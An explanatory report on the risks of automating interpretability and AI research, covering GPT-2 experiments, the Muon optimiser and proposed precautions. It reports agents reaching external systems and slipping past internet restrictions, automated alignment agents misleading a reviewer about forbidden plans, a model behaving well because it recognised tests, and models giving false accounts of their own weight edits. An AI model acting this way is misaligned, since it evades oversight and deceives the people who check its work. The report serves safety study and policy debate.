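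The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI held back longest, was only slightly more convincing than the 774-million-parameter version that was already public. Readers gave its text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the smaller version. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it released the largest version, but acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat.

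Withholding GPT-2 could only have worked for a while. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated it, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion weights. The original GPT-2 took a week to train and cost about $43,000. According to *nanochat*, anyone can now train a model of the same level in about two hours for $48.

OpenAI worried that people would misuse GPT-2's output, not that GPT-2 would act by itself. An experiment that explains one of GPT-2's attention heads adds almost nothing to the danger of misuse, because spammers have had the weights since 2019 and have much better models to choose from.

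### New functions for an old network

GPT-2's abilities aren't completely fixed, though, because a larger model can write extra weights for it. Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues (2026), in *Program-as-Weights*, describe a system that does this for small jobs that are hard to write as ordinary code, such as spotting urgent emails or repairing badly formatted data:

1. A user describes the job in plain language.
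2. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights rewrites the description clearly and adds a few examples.
3. A second Qwen3 model of the same size, called the compiler, reads both texts and produces an adapter, a small set of additional weights.
4. GPT-2 runs with the adapter attached and the rewritten description in front of each input. Its original weights stay the same.

The adapter adds a correction to the result of each matrix it applies to:

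output = *Wx* + *BAx*

Here *x* is the input, *W* is GPT-2's own matrix, and *A* and *B* are much thinner matrices from the adapter. If *W* has 768 rows and columns, it contains 589,824 numbers, while *A* and *B* together contain 98,304. The compiler makes *A* and *B* by blending 64 stock patterns for each type of matrix, so it only has to set the proportions.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on FuzzyBench, their own collection of such jobs, and on older tests such as finding spam in YouTube comments and telling whether an IMDB film review is positive. "Prompted" models in the table received only a written description of the job.

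| Model | FuzzyBench | YouTube | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, prompted | 9.8% | 52.8% | 66.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, prompted | 52.2% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| Qwen3 32B, prompted | 68.7% | 93.6% | 94.6% |
| GPT-2 small with adapters | 54.4% | 93.6% | 82.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B with adapters | 73.8% | 90.4% | 90.6% |

GPT-2 small with adapters scored 54.4% on FuzzyBench, slightly better than a prompted model with about 65 times as many weights. The results don't include GPT-2 without an adapter, so we can't calculate exactly how much the adapters helped. But prompted Qwen3 0.6B scored only 9.8%, even though it is about five times as large as GPT-2 small and was trained to follow instructions. This suggests that most of GPT-2's score probably comes from the adapters.

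The FuzzyBench scores are inflated because the same language model generated the training and test jobs. Qwen3 0.6B with adapters scored 73.8% on FuzzyBench but 50.7% on 1,618 jobs that users submitted. The latter score is about the same as the prompted 32B model's.

The compiler learned to write adapters through ordinary training on ten million examples. Nobody had to understand GPT-2's circuits, so this isn't evidence that interpretability makes models more capable. It does show that a network's size doesn't reliably indicate what it can do once a larger model adds weights to it. Anyone can download the compiler for GPT-2 for free from ProgramAsWeights.

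Still, each adapter does one narrow job with a short, checkable answer. Zhang and colleagues combined ten such functions into a system that scored 93% on a test of software tool use, so narrow functions can do part of an agent's work. Planning an experiment is harder to split into narrow functions, because the right next step depends on everything that happened before. GPT-2 remains a very safe model to experiment on, although a collection of adapters makes it more useful than it was in 2019.

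### The investigator doesn't get weaker

An agent that can write code to study GPT-2 can write code for other purposes. What it could do depends on its abilities, its permissions and the machines it can reach, and loading a smaller network changes none of these. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in 2026 in which agents under test reached external systems they weren't supposed to access.

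In *autoresearch*, Karpathy (2026) gives an agent a tiny language model and lets it try to improve the training overnight. The model itself poses very little danger, but the instructions tell users to start Claude or a similar agent and "disable all permissions", apparently so that it doesn't have to ask before each action. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that Karpathy also said the agent had internet access. The project's rules confine the agent to a single file, but an agent that acts without asking could open others.

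An agent is easier to restrict when it experiments on a small model. GPT-2 runs on a laptop, so the experiments need no cluster of expensive chips and no connection to a company's main systems. Its weights are public, so theft isn't a concern. Studying a frontier model means giving the agent some access to the model's internals, and the weights are among the most valuable files a company has. Working on GPT-2 therefore lets people give the agent much less access, but this helps only if they do limit the access.

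Experiments on GPT-2 could also make later investigators more capable. Barez suspected that GPT-6 Astra could edit small networks because its training had included similar experiments. A company that records thousands of agent experiments on GPT-2 could train its next model on the successful ones, even if it never used the findings about GPT-2.

### Which findings could apply elsewhere?

Some interpretability findings are true of only one network. Researchers can't use the list of 26 heads in GPT-2 small's Mary-and-John circuit to identify which heads to change in Claude. General mechanisms can carry over to other networks. Researchers first worked out the trigonometric method of addition in a one-layer network, then found a version of it in much larger language models. Fu and colleagues redesigned a layer partly because of findings about induction heads. Methods can also carry over, though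 not always equally well. For example, GPT-4's explanations of neurons got worse as the model being explained got larger.

It's hard to say how often such findings improve larger models, because so few interpretability findings have improved any model. Research on training methods provides better evidence, because its results are easy to compare across model sizes and contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun leave a public record of them.

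### From 12 layers to 24

Autoresearch was a direct test of whether an agent's findings on one small model help a larger one. The agent repeats a short cycle:

1. It changes the training program, for example the network's design or the size of its training steps.
2. It trains the network for five minutes.
3. It checks how well the network predicts text that wasn't in the training data.
4. It keeps the change if the prediction improved, and otherwise undoes it.

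At about 12 experiments an hour, an agent can run roughly 100 overnight. Kahn reports that an agent Karpathy ran for two days did 700 experiments and found 20 useful changes.

nanochat's *Leaderboard* records what happened next. The agent had worked on a 12-layer network. When Karpathy applied its changes to a 24-layer one, the time needed to reach GPT-2's level fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or by 11%. The quality held up, since five runs averaged 0.269 on a combined score of 22 tests, compared with 0.257 for the original GPT-2.

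This is a real transfer, but only between two small networks with the same basic design. The agent's 20 changes also saved less time than a single change suggested by a person, which was to use different training text. That switch accounted for most of a drop from 2.76 to 2.02 hours.

Kahn points out that the agent wasn't improving itself, because the network it tuned was much smaller and less sophisticated than the model behind the agent. But Karpathy expects all the frontier companies to work this way, with many agents tuning small models and the best ideas moving to "increasingly larger scales". He admits that a frontier model's training code is vastly more complicated than his 630 lines, but considers the remaining work "just engineering". If he is right, experiments on small models would be the normal first step towards a better frontier model, and we could tell little about their eventual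 effect from the size of the models they used.

Newer agents have produced ideas that still work in longer training runs. In *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra improved a network of 50 million weights in ten-minute runs. They pursued nine separate goals, such as using fewer weights, less memory or less training data, while keeping the network's predictions good enough. One agent cut the network to 13.2 million weights.

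Chen and colleagues then gave the collected ideas to a new search, which could combine or alter the ideas to improve predictions. After an hour of training, the resulting network encoded new text at 0.911 bits per byte, compared with 0.930 for the original design, a 2% improvement. The ideas still helped with six times as much training, although the new search may also have contributed improvements of its own. The two networks were almost the same size, so the experiment doesn't show whether the ideas would help a larger one.

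### How Muon reached models with a trillion weights

The best example of a method transferring from small models to much larger ones is Muon, an optimiser that came out of contests to train small models quickly. An optimiser is the part of a training program that sets how the weights change at each step. AdamW, the usual choice, adjusts the change to each weight separately, whereas Muon treats a whole matrix of weights as a unit.

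Muon starts with *M*, a running average of the recently calculated changes to the matrix. Any such matrix can be written as

*M* = *U S V*ᵀ

where *S* lists how strongly *M* acts in each of several independent directions. Muon replaces every strength in *S* with approximately 1, which leaves the step *UV*ᵀ. If *M* has a strength of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a step along *M* would almost ignore the weaker direction. Muon moves equally far in both.

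In early results, Muon cut the record time for training an image classifier to 94% accuracy on a single chip from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds, and reached GPT-2 small's performance 1.35 times as fast as the previous record (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024). The Chinese company Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, then used Muon to train a model with 16 billion weights on 5.7 trillion tokens.

According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot had to make two changes for that move: add weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights a little, and adjust how large a step Muon takes in different parts of the network. Muon has since helped to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, and *Effective Quantization of Muon Optimizer States* (2025) puts the largest of these models at about a trillion weights. That is around 8,000 times the size of GPT-2 small.

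Large training runs also split each matrix across many chips, which makes Muon harder to use because it needs the whole matrix. *DMuon* (2026) introduces software that handles this and keeps the time per training step within 2% of AdamW's on average. Using Muon at scale therefore took further research and engineering, but the central idea still worked.

People developed Muon, so a rule that kept AI agents away from GPT-2 but let people continue would not have stopped it. Muon was also unusual among the NanoGPT speedrun records. METR (2026) examined 77 successive records up to March 2026 and used Muon as its example of a breakthrough, meaning a new idea that others adopted widely. Many other records came from simpler changes, such as installing a newer version of the software.

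Four of the records credited an AI agent alongside a person, and METR rated none of them as deep. One made better use of the chip's memory. In another, an agent discovered that one of the program's settings had had no effect for months, which was an impressive find, but the fault was specific to that program. METR cautions that four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, and that the list leaves out ideas that failed.

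### Findings that shrank or reversed

Even Muon's benefit at larger sizes is disputed. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) found that optimisers of this kind trained models with under a billion weights up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion weights. A training run that takes 100 days with AdamW would take about 71 days at the first speed and 91 at the second.

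*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that such optimisers sped up training by a factor of about 1.4 across models with 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. The gain quickly vanished when the researchers incorrectly scaled settings such as the size of the training steps. Some improvements may therefore appear not to transfer to larger models only because the settings weren't adjusted correctly. Neither comparison covers the largest models. The companies' choice of Muon for those models suggests that it helps, but doesn't show how much.

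Karpathy ran into the same problem with a simpler setting, the batch size, which is the amount of text the network processes before each update. He had tuned it on a 12-layer network and settled on about half a million tokens, but a 26-layer network did better with a million. He then wrote a formula that calculates the batch size from the number of layers, and that formula did transfer.

Agents may not notice when they need to recheck small-model results on a larger model. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that worked on an image classifier with 5.8 million weights and then on one with 22 million. Turning off mixup, a method that trains on blends of two images, raised the smaller network's accuracy by 0.68 percentage points, but turning it on raised the larger network's accuracy by 0.77 points. Label smoothing, another standard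 technique, also went from harmful to helpful. The agent carried over its old settings without flagging the change, and rechecked them only after a person intervened.

The larger classifier also had to distinguish 100 kinds of object instead of 10, and the paper attributes the reversals to that. So this case shows that findings can depend on the task, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Weight edits may also help less in larger models. The smallest Qwen model gained far more from its edit than the 27-billion-parameter one, but it had a much worse looping problem to fix.

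These failures reduce the risk from each finding, but they offer limited protection overall. A company with a frontier model can test a promising idea on a medium-sized network and drop it if it doesn't work. It needs only a few of its thousands of cheap experiments to succeed, and nobody can reliably predict which ones will.

### Four kinds of experiment

The model being studied poses the most risk when it is a frontier model, because an experiment could remove its safety training or make it more capable. The agent doing the research poses a risk whenever it runs its own code. The risk from the findings is hardest to rate for GPT-2, because the typical result applies only to one small network, but the Muon optimizer came to be used in training frontier models. These ratings are judgments that assume ordinary permissions and no special precautions.

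| Experiment | Subject | Investigator | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, with human-written code | **Very low.** GPT-2 can't plan, and its weights are already public. | **Very low.** The program runs only the steps a person wrote. | **Low, with rare exceptions.** Most results are specific to GPT-2, but people developed Muon on small networks. |
| GPT-2, studied by a frontier agent | **Very low.** Adapters can add narrow functions, but not the ability to run research. | **Medium to high.** The agent writes and runs its own code, and may have internet access. | **Low to medium.** Each result is no more likely to transfer, but an agent can produce hundreds in days. |
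| Frontier model, studied by another model | **High.** The subject is already capable, and an edit could weaken its safety training. | **High.** The agent has the same abilities and also needs access to a frontier model's internals. | **High.** The results apply to a frontier model without any change of scale, and probably to similar ones. |
| Frontier model, studying itself | **High.** The same dangers apply to the copy under study. | **High.** A model with bad goals could also hide evidence of them. | **Highest.** A useful change can go straight into the next investigator, although the gains measured in smaller self-editing models were modest. |

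## What precautions have been proposed, and what would they cost?

*AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* (RicG, 2023) proposes ruling out the riskiest of these experiments, in which a model studies itself. It argues that no laboratory should let an AI look at its own weights, and that developers should train models not to extend their own abilities. Most later proposals allow the research but attach conditions to it.

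### Could anyone enforce a ban on self-inspection?

The ban would prevent the most direct form of the loop, in which a model uses what it learns about its own network to become a better investigator. It would still allow indirect forms, such as one model studying another and the company using the results to build a third.

It's also hard to define what counts as a model's own weights. When Fan and colleagues had Qwen repair a damaged copy of itself, the model read only the copy, which differed from the original in eight rows of one matrix, so a literal ban would have permitted the experiment. A company could comply with such a ban by changing a few weights before handing over the file. A workable rule would have to cover similar models, such as the previous version, but it might then forbid a company from using its current model to examine the next one.

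The ban is unenforceable on private machines. Qwen3.5-27B is free to download, and each of the sessions behind its largest gains took a few hours on a single graphics processor. The ban makes more sense for closed models, because their weights are on the company's servers. A model can read them only if someone gives it access, and an auditor could check who did. The most capable models are mostly closed, and an open model that gains about one point per session by editing itself is not yet much of a worry.

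The ban might also deprive people of some good explanations. Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* cites a 2025 finding that models trained to explain their own computations did so better than other models trained to explain them. Losing Qwen's kind of repair would matter less, since engineers can usually restore a damaged model from a clean copy.

### Using only narrow tools

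RicG did not object to narrow tools for interpretability, as opposed to intelligent machines that do the research. OpenAI uses such tools on a large scale. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers read the activations behind every token that OpenAI's models generate in much of their tool-using work, and pass possible problems to automated investigators.

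If people used only narrow tools, the third link would fail, because language models wouldn't be doing the research and so a better model wouldn't improve it. People would have to choose the questions and follow up on surprising results themselves, which agents have only recently begun to do.

This may be less of a loss than it seems, because simple tools have produced some of the most useful results. Nanda gives an example from Anthropic in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in tests, but only because it had recognised them as tests. The researchers took the difference between its activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", then subtracted it while the model ran. Claude then seemed to stop treating the tests as tests, so the researchers could try to measure its behaviour again.

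Qwen used almost the same arithmetic to find the direction it weakened in its own weights, so a general model can use a narrow tool. One commenter told RicG that most alignment researchers had outside tools in mind, and RicG replied that an AI could use the same tools on itself. A rule of this kind would have to restrict which models may use the tools.

### Asking a person first

The strictest form of human oversight would have a person approve every experiment before the agent runs it, which would slow the first link to human speed. Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take one person about 117 hours, or nearly three working weeks. The reviewer would also have to approve many experiments that turn out to be useless.

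Fan and colleagues propose a lighter rule, under which people would evaluate every new version a model makes of itself, for safety as well as task performance, and a person would have to confirm it before anyone used it. This would interrupt the third link, because an edited model couldn't write the next edit until someone had agreed. It would also take much less time. In Zhang and Li's experiment, eight sessions in each of five generations led to only four accepted edits, so a person would have had four decisions to make.

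Each decision could still be difficult, because the model's own account of an edit is little help. In *Self-WSP* (2026), language models edited their own weights, and many of their explanations for the kept edits were empty, described a different part of the network or had nothing to do with weights. The key edit behind the best model on one maths test came with a claim that someone had mistakenly multiplied the weights by −1.9795, which the paper treats as a hallucination. In one version of the experiment, more than 40% of the rounds that kept an edit lowered accuracy on problems set aside for checking. A person who approved edits because they sounded reasonable would let many bad ones through.

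Independent tests are a better basis for approval, but they detect only the changes that somebody thought to test for. Quintin Pope, Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler have worked on a method for finding unexpected changes. A program collects many texts from the old and new models, groups them by topic and attitude, and has a language model label each group. If 90% of the texts in a group labelled "positive statements about geese" come from the new model, the change has probably made the model more positive about geese.

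Small shifts can also add up over many rounds, and Pope warns that a mild bias in one model can grow when that model shapes the training of the next. Suppose each edit makes a model agree with false statements 0.5 percentage points more often, and the test detects only changes above 2 points. Twenty edits could each pass the test and together raise the rate of agreement by 10 points. The reviewer should therefore compare each new model with the original as well as with its predecessor.

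That comparison requires a record of what came before. Fan and colleagues point out that each edit is code that acts on named weights, so people can read it, compare it with others and undo it, as programmers do with changes to software. Zhang and Li's system already lists every candidate edit from every generation, with the parts of the network it changed and its test result. Keeping such a record for oversight takes almost no resources, but the editing model can search it too, which could speed up the loop. Undoing an edit restores the weights but can't reverse anything the edited model did while running.

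### Cutting the investigator off from the internet

OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that training frontier models without live internet access is the responsible approach for now. It runs them in restricted environments on a cluster with no outside connection, and has its strongest models try to break out.

Isolation limits the harm an investigator could do elsewhere during its research, but it doesn't break any link of the loop. RicG's model needs only its weights and something to write on, and Qwen edited itself in a session that blocked any code using the network.

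A company can enforce this on its own machines, though not perfectly. In September an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Help Net Security reports that the stricter environments took a lot of engineering and delayed OpenAI's frontier research, and that the extra monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a serious violation is false.

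Isolation may harm the research itself less. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, removed one resource at a time from a team of AI agents that was trying to make a model less sycophantic. Removing internet access did not detectably worsen the agents' results, but their score fell from 29.4% to 20.7% when they lost a survey of earlier research. Each condition had only one run, but the results suggest giving an isolated investigator a library of papers in advance.

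### Thresholds and safety cases

In their safety frameworks, developers have set thresholds for automated AI research as well as for dangers such as hacking. A threshold is a level of ability at which the company has said it will add safeguards or stop. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, partly because of early signs that Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

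A threshold for automated research would act on the whole loop, but a company would need a measurement to decide when to stop. The companies' indices don't measure the speed of research, and estimates of the loop gain fall on both sides of 1, so neither is suitable.

Another difficulty is that risk assessments may not cover an investigator model that is never released. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its assessments to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases involving models that get around oversight. The newer process from November does require a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use.

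OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, goes further and proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable, as already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

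Safety cases would interrupt the loop at the point where a discovery becomes a new model. But the proposal is about reinforcement learning, and Fan and colleagues edited weights without a training run. If weight editing produced large gains in a frontier model, a company could make those edits without a safety case. Requiring one for any substantial change to the weights would cover such edits.

The main drawback is delay. OpenAI says its new requirements slow its releases, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra altogether. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubted that the safety-case plan would be enough, but thought carrying it out in full would be far better than current practice.

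The company can also change these rules, since they are its own. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules because they were out of date. A company that stops alone can also lose ground to competitors. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane asks Congress on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national rules that depend on what a model can do. A later OpenAI proposal would have all developers show that their safeguards work before passing shared limits, but it leaves the exact threshold open, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

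### The case for automating

Each of these restrictions slows interpretability or makes it more expensive, and human researchers are already slow compared with the companies. Researchers needed more than three years to get from modular addition to modular multiplication. Less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had a candidate to succeed it. Nanda's team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and he doesn't think he learned much in the first half of that year. If people do all the work by hand, they may still be explaining one model after its developer has replaced it twice.

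The best evidence that AI can speed up safety work comes from Anthropic. Chen and colleagues built automated alignment researchers, which are agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, and gave them ten common failures to fix in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. For each failure:

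1. Four agents surveyed earlier research.
2. Five others proposed training methods and described each one in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it.
5. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

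The score on each test is the share of the remaining gap that the method closes:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of its gap to 1. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on three to five tests. For two tests with shares of 0.4 and 0.1, the geometric mean is √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2. If either share were zero, the score would be zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving the model on one test and neglecting the rest.

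For all ten failures, the best method also helped on a test the agents had never seen, and it still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

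Chen and colleagues decline to call this a direct comparison. The people submitted an idea and never saw how it scored, whereas the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' result is also the highest of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it. A fairer test would let the people see their scores and try again. The agents are much cheaper, though, at about $4 an hour for the model compared with $150 for a researcher.

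The agents also cheated occasionally. A check after the runs found 39 cases among 1,601 methods. In most of them, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In eight, the agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the 39 cases became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

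In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the early version's score on this audit, so the comparison probably makes that version look better than it is. Still, a weaker model improved a stronger one without looking at its weights, so a ban on self-inspection would not have applied.

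Little of this work was interpretability. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of the methods retrained the model on its own better answers. The exception was jailbreaks, where methods combined training with editing a direction that interpretability researchers had found to be linked to refusing requests. The experiment is good evidence that safety work can be automated when its results can be scored reliably, but much weaker evidence that the search for explanations can be automated.

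### A doctor who corrects the model

Barez's agenda would test explanations by whether they help an expert catch a mistake. He imagines a family doctor who doubts a diagnosis suggested by an AI. The system reports that the model linked the patient's tiredness to iron deficiency because this is common at the patient's age. The doctor knows that the patient belongs to a group in which the link is weaker, and says so. An agent then turns the correction into a hypothesis about the network, finds the parts responsible, compares several ways to change them, makes the best change permanent and checks for side effects, such as the model no longer considering iron deficiency in other patients.

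The agenda is a plan, not a working system, and it divides this process into eight research questions. It deliberately joins the first two links by having the same agent explain the network and improve it. The loop stays open because a doctor decides when something is wrong and the agent edits a medical model rather than itself. But the doctor can judge only the medicine, so detecting any other damage from an edit depends on tests that the agent itself runs. That damage could build up as thousands of experts make corrections.

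### A safeguard that can fail

Nanda doubts that explanations of a model's workings could show that it is safe, even if automation produced many more of them. He once hoped that interpretability would provide highly reliable safeguards for very advanced AI, but he no longer expects that from current methods. Researchers can miss things, and failing to find deception doesn't prove that there is none. Observing a model's behaviour has equally serious problems, since a model may recognise that it is being tested. In his talk, he says that interpretability is "not a silver bullet" but can help other areas of safety in many ways.

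An unreliable safeguard is still useful if it fails in different cases from the others. Suppose that ordinary tests miss 20% of dangerous models and a check of their activations misses 50%. Together they miss only 10% if their misses are unrelated, but the activation check adds nothing if it misses every model that the tests miss. Nanda leaves open whether huge numbers of AI researchers could find something much better, because he doesn't feel able to predict their results.

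A ban that delays interpretability would remove one imperfect layer of protection. That would be a real loss, but a smaller one than losing the only way to make AI safe.

### Would automation help safety more than capability?

RicG thought that successful interpretability would eventually help capability much more than safety, though it might pass through a middle stage where it could expose deception without helping a model rebuild itself. Pope is more hopeful about new training algorithms and network designs. He thinks most of them don't favour any particular values, and that existing alignment methods would probably still work on them after some adjustment. He worries more about models that choose their own training data, because a model's behaviour comes mostly from its data.

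Chen and colleagues' agents made rapid progress on safety because each attempt took half an hour and ended in a score. With maths tests in place of safety tests, the same setup would search for ways to improve maths performance. Studying failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days requires long, expensive runs, so Chen and colleagues fear that alignment could improve more slowly than capability. They also cite a warning by Bowkis and colleagues that an automated researcher can be dangerous on tasks people find hard to judge, because its mistakes may go unnoticed.

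How companies divide AI-run research between safety and other work also matters. In one week of July, safety research used about twice as large a share of the computing power in Anthropic's AI-run research as in its AI research overall, but most of the AI-run research was still on other topics.

Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which experiments will succeed, so that safety researchers can run slow experiments only on their most promising ideas. Capabilities researchers could use the same predictions.
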